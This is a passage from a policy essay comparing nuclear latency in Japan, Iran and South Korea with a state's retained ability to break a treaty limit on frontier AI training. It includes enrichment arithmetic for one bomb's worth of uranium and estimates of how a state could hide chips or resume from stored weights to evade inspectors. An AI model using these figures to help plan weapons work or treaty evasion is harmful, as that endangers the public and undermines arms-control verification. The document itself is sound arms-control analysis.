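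None of these changes would bring Japan closer to making a bomb. If anything, they would tie it more closely to American weapons, and a country that trusts its ally's arsenal has less reason to want its own. China sees the changes differently, and *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording* (Sun, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese expert who calls the discussion an attempt to dismantle Japan's postwar restrictions. People who say the world accepts Japan's capability mean that its allies and the inspectors do.

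### Iran and the one-year target

Iran ratified the treaty in 1970. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed an enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz, and in 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed another, dug into a mountain at Fordow. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with those three countries plus Germany, Russia and China. The United States wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, to give inspectors time to notice a breakout and governments time to respond.

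The negotiators used "breakout time" to mean the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not including the time to build the bomb itself. They could calculate breakout time because they defined it this narrowly.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). To turn F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, a plant must supply

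SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. The IAEA's bomb quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, which means 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, each kilogram takes about 193 SWU, or 5,360 for the whole amount. Starting from reactor fuel at 3.67%, and stopping when the waste is back at the natural share, each kilogram takes only about 52 SWU, or 1,460 in all. That route uses up some 840 kg of low-enriched uranium.

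Before the deal, Iran had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium and was enriching with about 10,200 centrifuges. Nearly all were IR-1s, an old type that provides roughly 0.9 SWU a year each. Together they supplied about 9,200 SWU a year, so the 1,460 SWU would have taken just under two months.

Under the deal Iran could enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, enriched to no more than 3.67%. That gas contains 203 kg of uranium, and enriching all of it further would take about 350 SWU and yield 6.7 kg of weapons-grade uranium. Iran would have to make the other 21.1 kg from natural uranium, which would take about 4,060 SWU. The 5,060 centrifuges supply about 4,550 SWU a year, so the total of about 4,400 SWU would take a little under twelve months. The table shows what each limit would have achieved without the other.

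| Months to one bomb's worth of uranium | Several tonnes of low-enriched uranium | 300 kg cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,200 centrifuges | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| 5,060 centrifuges | 3.8 | 11.6 |

Neither limit alone would have given even six months' warning. The result also depends on the capacity of the centrifuges: at 0.7 SWU each, the last figure rises to 15 months, and at 1.0 it falls to ten and a half. It assumes, too, that Iran would not reinstall the roughly 13,000 centrifuges it had to remove, which is why the deal put them in storage monitored by inspectors. The method appeals to people thinking about AI treaties because it turns a political aim, a year's warning, into numbers that an inspector can check.

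The weakness of the Iran nuclear deal was that its main limits would expire, those on centrifuges after about ten years and the stockpile cap after fifteen. President Obama conceded that by years 13 to 15 the breakout time might shrink almost to zero. The Israeli government argued that Iran could comply with the deal and wait out the limits. Supporters answered that without a deal, Iran would immediately be two months from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

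### Withdrawal, strikes and a missing stockpile

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year. It exceeded the stockpile cap in July 2019, resumed enrichment to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60% that April. By 2024 American officials put its breakout time at one or two weeks.

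Iran's 60% enriched uranium alarmed people so much because enriching it to 90% takes only about 60 SWU for one bomb's worth, roughly 1% of the work required when starting from natural uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium at 60% when the strikes began, enough for nine or ten bombs.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and American bombers hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, according to Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). But Iran has never accounted for its highly enriched uranium, and nobody outside the country can say whether it is still accessible or buried under Isfahan. If Iran can still get at it, a single cascade of 174 of its better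 centrifuges, at about 5 SWU each, could enrich enough for a bomb in under four weeks, and the cascade would fit in an ordinary workshop. If the uranium is buried, Iran is much further from a bomb.

The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, acknowledged in November 2026 that the agency did not know where the material was or what had happened to it (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي*). He and the Iranians had agreed in Cairo in 2025 on how inspectors might return to the bombed sites, but Tehran now wants a wider political settlement first. The United States has been at war with Iran for nine months, although neither it nor Israel has made major strikes on nuclear sites since 2025. Since February inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr power station.

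The board has slowly increased pressure on Iran. In June 2026 it demanded urgent access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). In September it reported Iran's non-compliance to the Council, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", a day after Iran, Russia and China declared that full inspections would have to wait until the attacks and threats ended.

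Iranian officials argued that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, would learn whatever inspectors learned and could use the information to choose targets. A government that expects to be bombed will hesitate to show its rivals where its most valuable assets are, whether or not it has something to hide.

### What explains the difference

By the narrow measure used for Iran, Japan's breakout time is close to zero because it already has the material. The plutonium on its own soil is more than 1,200 times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb, and the agency assumes a state could turn unirradiated mixed oxide into metal bomb parts in one to three weeks.

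Iran had a poor fuel-supply case for enriching uranium, and Japan's case for separating plutonium is not much better. A large power reactor needs more than 100,000 SWU a year, so the 5,060 centrifuges could have met less than a twentieth of Bushehr's needs, and Russia supplied that reactor's fuel anyway. Japan has many more reactors, but it used none of its separated plutonium in 2025, and Samuels and Schoff judged in 2013 that neither the economics nor the engineering of its plutonium programme was working.

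Inspections don't fully explain the different treatment either. While the 2015 deal was in force, Iran accepted closer monitoring than Japan did, including access to its uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, but the United States still left the deal. Inspectors have had far less access in Iran than in Japan since 2021, and especially since the strikes, but Japan's capability had been accepted and Iran's opposed long before then.

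Openness and past conduct explain more of the difference. Iran hid its plants, and the IAEA concluded in 2015 that it had run a coordinated weapons effort until 2003. Japan's studies were also secret, but as far as anyone knows they stayed on paper, and Japan publishes its plutonium accounts down to the kilogram. US hostility cannot fully explain the opposition to Iran, because Russia and China also voted for UN sanctions on it between 2006 and 2010. Still, governments forgive some records more easily than others. Brazil enriches uranium today despite its navy's secrecy and without having signed the Additional Protocol. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its records for Tokai showed about 206 kg more plutonium than measurements could find. No crisis followed, even though 59 kg, enough for seven bombs, remained unexplained after a recalculation.

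The United States also protects Japan and supplies much of its nuclear industry, so it can both reassure Tokyo and punish it. Kubo's hedge was a way to keep that protection. The United States and Israel see Iran's capability as a threat to themselves or their friends, and both have the aircraft to attack it. A state's past conduct seems to determine how many governments object to its capability, while enmity seems to determine whether any of them will use force. China objects to Japan's capability, but it has no finding by inspectors to cite, and it would have to confront an American ally to act. A state that gave up frontier AI but kept the means to build it should expect others to consider its past conduct and its friends as well as its breakout time.

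### South Korea's request

South Korea is a good test of the alliance explanation. It is a treaty ally with American troops on its soil, accepts the Additional Protocol, and runs more than two dozen reactors on enriched uranium bought abroad. It needs reactor fuel more than Iran ever did. Yet under its nuclear agreement with the United States it may not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel from American sources without American consent, and Washington has never given it anything like Japan's advance approval.

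South Korea's record differs from Japan's. It had a weapons programme in the 1970s, and Samuels and Schoff recall that the laboratory experiments it disclosed in 2004 had produced nearly weapons-grade uranium. The timing also differed. Japan already had a finished plant in 1977, and it is harder for an ally to close a plant than to refuse permission for one.

President Trump now supports civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, as well as its plan for nuclear-powered submarines, which would run on uranium enriched to just under 20%, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026). The two countries have not yet reached a deal. In The Korea Times' *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026), Leif-Eric Easley of Ewha Womans University expects close scrutiny from Congress,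 and a former vice defence minister warns that the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, may add conditions. Seoul hopes to fuel the submarines under a separate military agreement, without waiting for the enrichment dispute to be settled. The allies held one round of talks in June and had not scheduled another, according to a late-October report quoted in The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026).

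Washington has shown it is willing to let Saudi Arabia enrich, and The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) protested that Seoul was getting worse terms. The complaint is persuasive. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would quickly follow if Iran built a bomb. South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol said in January 2023 that his country could quickly get its own bomb if the threat from North Korea grew, though he reaffirmed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that April. If need for the fuel decided these cases, Seoul would be ahead of Riyadh, which has no power reactors to supply. What each country can offer Washington at the time evidently matters a good deal, and that can change with a president or a trade dispute. Presidents Lee and Trump are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to UA.News' *Seul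 oczekuje pełnego wznowienia wymiany wywiadowczej z USA*, and Seoul wants to get the talks moving again.

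## Whether a retained capability undermines the promise

Anyone who distrusts a latent state's promise is probably reasoning along these lines:

1. A promise holds when breaking it is costly or slow.
2. Latency lets a state break its promise quickly.
3. Therefore latency weakens the promise.

A retained capability doesn't by itself undermine the promise, because a government that can break it quickly may still face heavy penalties for doing so. If a government would lose its main ally and much of its trade by building a bomb, it has a reason to abstain whether the work takes six weeks or six years. A sceptic must also show either that a fast breakout would bring only light penalties or that penalties alone cannot restrain a government.

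### Cost and delay

The threat of sanctions alone seems to have restrained many governments. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* argues that leaders weigh the risk of American sanctions before starting a weapons programme, and that those who depend heavily on the United States economically or for security are much less likely to start one. This would explain why sanctions look so ineffective, since the only regimes to seek the bomb since the late 1970s have been insulated and inward-looking, with the least to lose from sanctions. The argument does not depend on breakout time. Its weakness is that a government deterred by the threat of sanctions looks the same as one that never wanted a bomb, so nobody can say how many governments kept their promises because of the threat.

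Speed matters mainly because it gives other countries less time to interfere. During a breakout, they can apply economic pressure, offer aid or protection, or attack the plants. Once the bomb exists, they can punish a country that built it in a month as severely as one that took ten years. Latency therefore weakens a promise most when the government making it fears interference more than punishment. North Korea, which has been under UN sanctions since its first test, looks like such a government. Germany and Japan depend on exports and American protection, so they would have much more to fear from punishment after building a bomb.

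A latent capability does not guarantee a quick breakout either. Iraq spent much of the 1980s building up its nuclear infrastructure, and in August 1990, just after invading Kuwait, it began a crash programme to produce one crude bomb by the following April. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* recounts that the American-led ground war began on 24 February 1991 and was over in four days, before the bomb was due. It isn't clear that Iraq would have met its deadline anyway.

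A state must also want to break its promise, and latency may weaken that desire. In a talk in December 2024, Fuhrmann argued that latency is on balance good for the non-proliferation regime, because it gives worried governments some of the benefits of a bomb without the penalties for building one. He thinks more of them would have built one if latency had no political value. No one can test this directly, but it is a serious objection to the sceptic's argument, because a government that has to choose between a bomb and no nuclear capability at all may choose the bomb.

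### Three ways to deter without a bomb

Fuhrmann's theory explains what those benefits are. To deter an attack, a state needs the ability to hurt the attacker and some chance that it would do so. The attacker must also believe that it won't be hurt if it holds back. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a gunman who says he'll shoot if you take another step is also promising not to shoot if you stop. Fuhrmann thinks a state without a bomb can meet these requirements in three ways, and each relates differently to the promise not to build one.

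In *deterrence by proliferation*, a state threatens to acquire nuclear weapons if others harm its interests. In 1961, for example, President Nasser said that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Such a threat works only if others also believe a conditional promise, that the state will not acquire the weapons if they leave its interests alone. If Israel had thought that Egypt would build a bomb regardless, Nasser's threat would have given it no reason to hold back.

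In *deterrence by delayed attack*, a state threatens to build a bomb after a war starts and then use it. Japan's neighbours might consider this possibility, since Japan could probably build a crude device quickly. This kind of deterrence depends more on how fast the state could build a bomb than on its peacetime intentions.

*Deterrence by doubt* works because others suspect that a state may already have a bomb. Before the 1991 ground war, the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, wondered whether Iraq might use a nuclear device on his troops. A state that wants this protection benefits when others don't believe its promise.

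The threat to break out has three weaknesses as a deterrent. First, the punishment comes late, so an attacker may not think that far ahead, may expect to win first, or may care less about punishment that falls on its successors. Second, breaking out is a heavy burden for the state that does it, so the threat is hard to believe over anything minor. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody expected Japan to build a bomb in response. Third, the threat may provoke rivals to arm or attack. Fuhrmann and a colleague counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants to stop it from getting the bomb.

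Fuhrmann concludes that latency can deter only under certain conditions. The state needs enrichment or reprocessing plants that its rivals know about, and the stakes must be high enough to make a breakout plausible. During the Falklands war in 1982, for example, US National Security Council staff thought a humiliating defeat would virtually guarantee an Argentine bomb. The state must also convince others that it will not build a bomb unless threatened, which Fuhrmann calls restraint. Restraint is essential for deterrence by proliferation, and it lowers the risk of provoking an attack in the other two cases, but it also dispels the doubt that a bluffing state relies on.

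### What happened when a rival became latent

Fuhrmann tested the theory on pairs of rival countries between 1946 and 2010. He measured how similar their foreign policies were by comparing their votes at the United Nations, and looked at what happened after one of them gained the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. He also separated the latent states that were racing for a bomb from the restrained ones that were hedging.

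Fuhrmann used a method called difference-in-differences. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because UN voting also changes for other reasons, such as the end of the Cold War. Suppose that two rivals vote alike 40% of the time before one becomes latent and 46% afterwards, while a similar pair in which neither becomes latent goes from 40% to 42% over the same years. The estimated effect of latency is the extra four percentage points. Fuhrmann also used matching and weighting to make the comparison pairs resemble the pairs in which one state became latent.

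When the latent state was restrained, the two rivals' policies became 8 to 12% more similar, and the effect lasted for at least six years. When the state was racing for a bomb, their policies became 10 to 32% less similar. In the same talk, Fuhrmann reported that restrained latent states also faced fewer international crises and deterred rivals from building nuclear weapons. States that were racing had less reliable deterrence and faced arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

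These results count against the sceptic's argument, because a rival that thought a promise worthless would be unlikely to move closer to the state that made it. But the measure shows only that two countries' votes converged, not which country moved, and a latent state that wanted to calm its rival might well have done the moving. In the racing cases, worsening relations may have caused the race rather than resulted from it, since governments often race for a bomb for that reason. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between pairs of countries, but a quarrel that began at the same time as the new plant can still look like an effect of the plant.

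### Why other scholars found the opposite

Mehta and Whitlark had earlier reached a much gloomier conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), reporting that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent states were no less likely than others to be the targets of military disputes, and they were more likely to face American sanctions. They also started more disputes. Mehta and Whitlark expected latency to do Iran more harm than good after the 2015 deal.

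The strikes on Iran in June 2025 fit Fuhrmann's theory almost as well as the view they seem to vindicate, because the Israeli government believed that Iran was racing for a bomb. They do count against one part of his theory, the argument he made in 2024 that working enrichment plants make preventive strikes less attractive because a country with such plants usually has many sites, may have secret ones, and can bury them. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's working plants anyway, even the buried one at Fordow. But he was right that material and knowledge are harder to destroy than buildings, as the search for Iran's missing uranium shows.

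Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers grouped the countries. Fuhrmann separates restrained from racing states, and he criticises earlier studies, including one of his own, for not identifying the conditions under which latency deters. An average over both groups depends on how many states are in each. If restraint raises similarity in UN voting by 10% and racing lowers it by 21%, the midpoints of Fuhrmann's ranges, the average effect is zero when about two-thirds of latent states are restrained and negative when fewer are. UN votes are not military disputes, so this calculation doesn't reproduce Mehta and Whitlark's findings, but it illustrates how latency could help one group and hurt another while the average effect is zero.

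The sorting is open to dispute. Whitlark and Mehta say that Spain, Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands had only energy programmes, while the other 27 latent states on their list had a weapons programme at some point or got the bomb. Fuhrmann counts Spain as a hedger, citing a 1987 report in *El País* that Spanish officials saw their ability to build a bomb as a powerful deterrent against countries in North Africa. Sorting states by whether they ever had a weapons programme would therefore give quite different groups from sorting them by whether they were racing when they became latent.

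The two teams also differ over what would have happened without latency. Whitlark and Mehta find that rivalries, alliances and economic capacity push states towards latency, and that energy needs generally don't. If countries in dangerous regions are the ones that build enrichment plants, latent states will have more than their share of disputes even if the plants cause none of them. Fuhrmann compares the same pair of states before and after latency, which guards better against this mistake. The teams also study different outcomes. *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024), the statistical chapter of his book, covers fatal military disputes, crises, foreign policy preferences and American troop deployments, but not sanctions. A latent state might find its rival more accommodating and still face American sanctions.

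Fuhrmann's design is the better guide to what latency causes, but his finding is good news for a neighbour who already knows that a latent state is restrained, and that is hard to find out. He coded what each state was doing with the help of records that often became public decades later, while neighbours had to guess at the time. Even colleagues can disagree about a state's intentions, as some Israeli officials have disagreed with Prime Minister Netanyahu about Iran's. Because intentions are so hard to judge, Fuhrmann calls his statistics secondary to his case studies.

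### Volpe's middle range

Tristan Volpe's *Atomic Leverage* (2017) examines states that used nuclear latency to extract concessions from a superpower. Japanese officials, for example, threatened to keep their civil nuclear programme free of restrictions while they pressed Washington to return Okinawa. Such a state must convince the United States both that it will build a bomb if its demands are refused and that it won't if they are met.

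The threat to build a bomb undermines the promise not to build one, and vice versa. A country with a few laboratories can easily promise not to build a bomb, but few will take its threat seriously. A country that can produce fissile material and turn it into a weapon can make a frightening threat, but others may conclude that it will build the bomb whatever they concede. Volpe therefore expects leverage to be greatest in a middle range, around the point where a state becomes able to make fissile material. Writing for the NPS Foundation, he compared the relationship between latency and leverage to an upside-down U.

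A superpower grants a concession to reduce the chance of a bomb, so the concession's value depends on how much lower that chance is if the superpower agrees than if it refuses.

| The latent state has | Chance of a bomb if the superpower refuses | Chance if it agrees | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few laboratories | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| A new enrichment plant | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| A stockpile and a warhead design | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

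The state in the middle row is in the best position to bargain, but not to be trusted. If a state has renounced a technology and only wants to be believed, it needs a low figure in the third column, and the state with a few laboratories has the lowest. If Volpe is right, every increase in latency makes reassurance harder, and a government that keeps more capability than it needs for civilian purposes invites suspicion that it wants bargaining leverage.

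Volpe's evidence consists of detailed case studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea in the article, and of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran in the book that followed, *Leveraging Latency* (2023). Case studies are good for learning what officials feared and why they gave way, but a handful can't establish the shape of a curve.

Fuhrmann disagrees about the states closest to a bomb. He expects a state's influence to keep growing as it gets closer, as long as it shows restraint, and he thinks Volpe underrates the tools for showing it. Volpe accepts that non-proliferation agreements can signal restraint, but argues that a believable signal is too burdensome once a state has produced fissile material. Japan is the obvious test, and it supports Fuhrmann, because the United States accepts Japan's promise despite its plutonium. But in return Japan accepts permanent inspections, publishes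 accounts of its plutonium and depends on American goodwill, which are roughly the kind of burdens Volpe had in mind.

### Signals that others believed

A signal of restraint is informative only if a government that secretly meant to break out would be reluctant to send it. Ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weak signal, since Iran and North Korea both did it. Signals that would make cheating harder have worked better.

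Openness is one of them, because a government without a secret plant risks little by letting inspectors in. Whitlark and Mehta, working with Eleonora Mattiacci, found that the United States made more cooperative overtures on average to latent states with open programmes. They give the example of Japan, which received significant American military and economic assistance after 1972. They also suggest a less trusting explanation, that Washington may have cultivated these countries to have something to withdraw if they started building a bomb.

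Latent states have also gained trust by avoiding work that only a bomb-maker needs, such as testing the explosive parts of a warhead or preparing a test site. This restraint is believable because a state that has never designed a warhead would need longer to build one after deciding to break out. It partly explains why Japan and Iran have different reputations. A state that gave up frontier AI would find it harder to show such restraint, because preparing a forbidden training run looks much like preparing a large permitted one. Both use the same chips, the same engineers and mostly the same software, so there may be no step like preparing a test site that the state could avoid.

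Dependence on a protector has probably counted for more than either. In the 1970s South Korea wanted to buy a reprocessing plant from France, officially for civilian use. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, wrote in a cable that Seoul had to understand that the whole security and political relationship was at stake. Because Washington could make that threat, it could also believe a South Korean promise, knowing what Seoul would lose by breaking it. But protectors have to keep providing security too. Fuhrmann found that American allies that became latent and showed restraint eventually had more US troops on their soil. He thinks Washington was worried that they might build a bomb and sent the troops to reassure them. If so, these allies' promises survived latency, but the United States had to do more to maintain them.

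Some states have made their promises more credible by giving up part of the capability. Libya gave up its centrifuge programme in 2003 in return for sanctions relief, and Iran put most of its centrifuges into storage under the 2015 deal. This signal depends less than any other on guessing a government's intentions, because it lengthens breakout time whatever the government wants. The United States still left the Iran deal while Iran was complying with it.

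## What a latent AI capability consists of

Libya could give up its centrifuges, and Iran could put most of its own into storage, because the negotiators knew which machines mattered. To get a similar agreement from a state renouncing frontier AI, negotiators would first have to work out which of its assets bring it closer to building a banned model, and by how much.

Suppose a treaty sets a fixed limit of 10^27 FLOP on the final training run of any model, fifty times the estimate for GPT-4. A government that decided to cross it would have to gather chips, find methods and a starting model, assemble data, train, refine the result and put it to use. Some of these steps can overlap, so an asset the government has kept shortens the breakout only if the government would otherwise have had to wait for it.

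### Chips, and somewhere to put them

Large training runs often take up to 90 days, according to a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that measures trends in AI, in a comment on the blog post *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run*. To fit 10^27 FLOP into 90 days, a state needs about 257,000 chips if each sustains 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, achieves in practice. With cooling and networking, these chips would draw around 350 megawatts.

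A state that kept a data centre of this size could start training at once. Otherwise it would have to build one. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest completion of a frontier data centre took about four months, and the fastest planned construction at gigawatt scale is twelve months. Finke uses these figures to propose that states give four months' notice before leaving an agreement. Buying the chips could take longer than building the data centre. A government that suddenly orders a quarter of a million chips reveals its plans to the seller, whose own government may block the sale.

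The chips need not be in the state's own territory, since even leading developers rent computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes that SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. But a renouncing state that rents abroad depends on the provider, which can see how large a job is and shut it off, so rented compute saves time only while the provider agrees. Compute that a foreign company operates on the state's own soil is harder to judge. The government could seize the site but might then have to run it without the operator's software, engineers or spare parts.

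A state may hide some of its chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, inspectors would find most unconcealed facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents (computing power measured in H100 chips). If a state concealed its facilities, nobody could rule out ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A facility of 100,000 would need about seven and a half months for the forbidden run, and one of 10,000 would need more than six years.

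The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also estimated what inspectors would miss. Its scenario *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, most of them because they sit in enormous data centres and the rest through sales records. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the untraced 1.5% would be 300,000, enough for the run above if one government held them all.

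In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, out of some 200 million worldwide. Such a project is expected to progress slowly for lack of compute. That may be true of a race to superintelligence, but the same chips could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 46 days. A hidden stock of chips that is harmless under a moving limit can therefore be more than enough to break a fixed one.

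### Methods, stored weights and data

Much of the knowledge needed to train a large model is public, in papers and shared code, but the leading developers keep their latest improvements secret. A state whose researchers continue to publish after it signs will keep up with the public part.

A state can also keep weights, which, unlike chips, preserve training already done. Suppose a national laboratory has trained a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, just inside the limit, and stored the weights. A later government could resume training from there. The remaining 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 chips 23 days, whereas starting from random weights would take them seven and a half months. In practice the saving would be smaller, because a network of a given size learns less and less from further training, and the best way past the limit might be to train a larger network from scratch. But a treaty that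 counted only the compute in each run would let a state exceed the limit over several runs without breaking the rules.

Taking stored weights away from a state is close to impossible because the state can hand them over and keep a copy. Iran, by contrast, no longer had the roughly 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium it shipped to Russia under the 2015 deal. *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, which accompanies a book against building superintelligence, would have states give an inspectorate, on request, copies of a model from during and after a monitored training run. Inspectors would then know how capable the stored model was, which would help them estimate breakout time but would not lengthen it.

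Open-weight models reduce the value of a state's own stored weights. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that capabilities that appear at the frontier will become widely available within a year. If so, every state can get a fairly recent starting model for free, and its stored weights add to its latency only if they are better. Open-weight models also complicate limits that move with the frontier. A state that had promised to stay two years behind the best model could download one that it was forbidden to train, so the promise would have to cover running and adapting other people's models as well as training new ones.

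Data is even easier to keep. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion fragments of text, which at four bytes each take up about 60 terabytes, or three large hard disks. Collecting and cleaning the text takes a team many months, but a renouncing state that has already done this need not repeat it. Worked solutions and practice tasks for the later stages of training are scarcer. A state could get some of them by putting questions to foreign models and saving the answers, though developers usually forbid customers to train rival models this way. If the state is compensated for renouncing with cheap access to those models, that access could also supply data for a breakout.

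### Training with a practised team

The final training run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Epoch concluded that a competitor who learned what worked could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost.

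A simple formula shows what that knowledge is worth in time:

T = k · C / (N · r)

C is the FLOP in the final run, N is the number of chips and r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. The multiplier k is the total compute, including experiments and failures, divided by the compute in the final run. OpenAI's spending in 2024 implies a k of about 10. The table gives T in months for a final run of 10^27 FLOP.

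| | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 250,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1: everything works first time | 76 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| k = 3: a practised team | 228 | 23 | 9.1 |
| k = 10: OpenAI's ratio in 2024 | 760 | 76 | 30 |

No team gets k down to 1, because large runs go wrong. A follower would probably need less than 10, because OpenAI was also exploring ideas for later models. The value of 3 is a guess at what good engineers might manage with published methods. If it is about right, a state with 250,000 chips gains more by keeping such engineers than by doubling its chips. Keeping them is also easy to defend, because they can stay in practice by training permitted models, which is ordinary work for a university or a company.

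Refinement, the phase after pretraining, uses the same chips and much of the same staff, and a state that has refined smaller models already has the software and tests for it. The number of chips needed to run the model grows with the number of users. A company with millions of customers needs a great many, but a government that wanted a model for its own weapons laboratories or for breaking into networks could run it on the chips that trained it. Having a domestic AI company with working products would therefore save the state time mostly if the breakout had an economic purpose.

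### Which step plays the part of enrichment

Scholars of nuclear latency settled on enrichment and reprocessing because those steps are slow, hard to hide and necessary. The closest equivalent in AI is chips. Very few factories make the most advanced chips, and without them a state that has the methods, data and engineers still can't produce a frontier model in any useful time. In the discussion under *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, one participant argued that if the world got rid of advanced AI chips, dangerous AI work would take a long time and be very easy to detect.

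*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower who both agree to pause. If the follower secretly carries on, the gap shrinks until the leader notices and acts or the pause ends. How much of the gap the follower can close in that time depends partly on the chips it kept.

The nuclear comparison depends on whether a state can make advanced chips or only owns them. A state that could make its own would be like one with a uranium enrichment plant, but hardly any state can do this alone. Even South Korea, where Samsung makes some of the most advanced chips, depends on Dutch machines to print them. A state that only owns chips is closer to one with a stockpile of uranium that someone else produced. Unlike that stockpile, which shrinks with use, a cluster can start training another forbidden model the day after it finishes one.

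The height of the limit also changes which step is hardest. If a treaty forbade runs above 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 chips could exceed the limit in 23 days, and many countries have or could rent that many. Most would then be short of people who had done such a run before, whose tacit knowledge inspectors cannot count. A low limit also makes chips harder to police, because smaller facilities give off weaker signs of their presence. *How to Catch a GPU* identifies the search for hidden facilities as the part of enforcement most likely to become unmanageable as thresholds fall. Chips can therefore play the role that enriched uranium plays in nuclear agreements when the limit is high, but much less well when it is low.

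### Three kinds of AI hedger

Narang sorted nuclear hedgers by their reasons for holding back, and his three types apply to AI with some changes. The AI version below is this reference's own classification. No state fits it yet, because none has renounced frontier AI. It describes how existing programmes would look if their governments agreed to renounce it.

A technical AI hedger sees no pressing need for its own frontier model, but has researchers, clusters and companies for ordinary reasons. In such a state, a science or industry ministry would probably pay for the work, researchers would publish it, many small users would share the chips, and official goals would concern how AI is used rather than how good it is compared with the world's best.

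An insurance AI hedger relies on models from an ally or from foreign companies, and prepares in case they cut off its access. Its government would probably insist on training weights at home, compare domestic models with the foreign ones they might have to replace, and keep a reserve of chips under its own control.

A hard AI hedger feels threatened by a rival's AI and has no supplier it trusts, but its politicians disagree about whether to develop frontier AI. Outsiders might notice that the armed forces or intelligence services are paying for general-purpose models, that the country has more compute than its known users could use, or that parliament keeps debating the question.

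South Korea's policies look the most like insurance against losing foreign models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five company-led teams to build domestic models, with a target of at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign ones. The target rises as the foreign models improve. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips, newer and faster than the H100, to the Korean government and Korean companies. In January 2026 the ministry dropped the team led by Naver, the country's largest search company, whose model contained a component with weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. These steps would make equal sense for a government that simply wanted a strong export industry.

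Japan looks more like a technical hedger. Since 2024 its economy ministry has paid for computing time for companies to train their own models, and a national research institute runs a cluster of about 6,100 Nvidia chips for universities and firms. That cluster would need about ten years for a run of 10^27 FLOP. The government is also putting large sums into Rapidus, a company trying to make advanced chips in Hokkaido, and justifies the spending partly by economic security. That is an insurance motive, but it concerns the supply of chips in general. Japan's AI policy doesn't state a hedge, but this is weak evidence either way, because the country's nuclear papers stayed secret for decades.

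Britain's ambitions for AI exceed its current public computing capacity. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government adopted in January 2025, urged the country to make AI as well as use AI from elsewhere, and called for a twentyfold increase in public compute by 2030. It also led to a state unit for "sovereign AI". But Britain's largest public AI cluster, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips and would need more than eleven years for the forbidden run. Britain's AI Security Institute is an unusual asset. Its staff test frontier models before release and know them well, though testing a model teaches them only part of what they would learn by training one.

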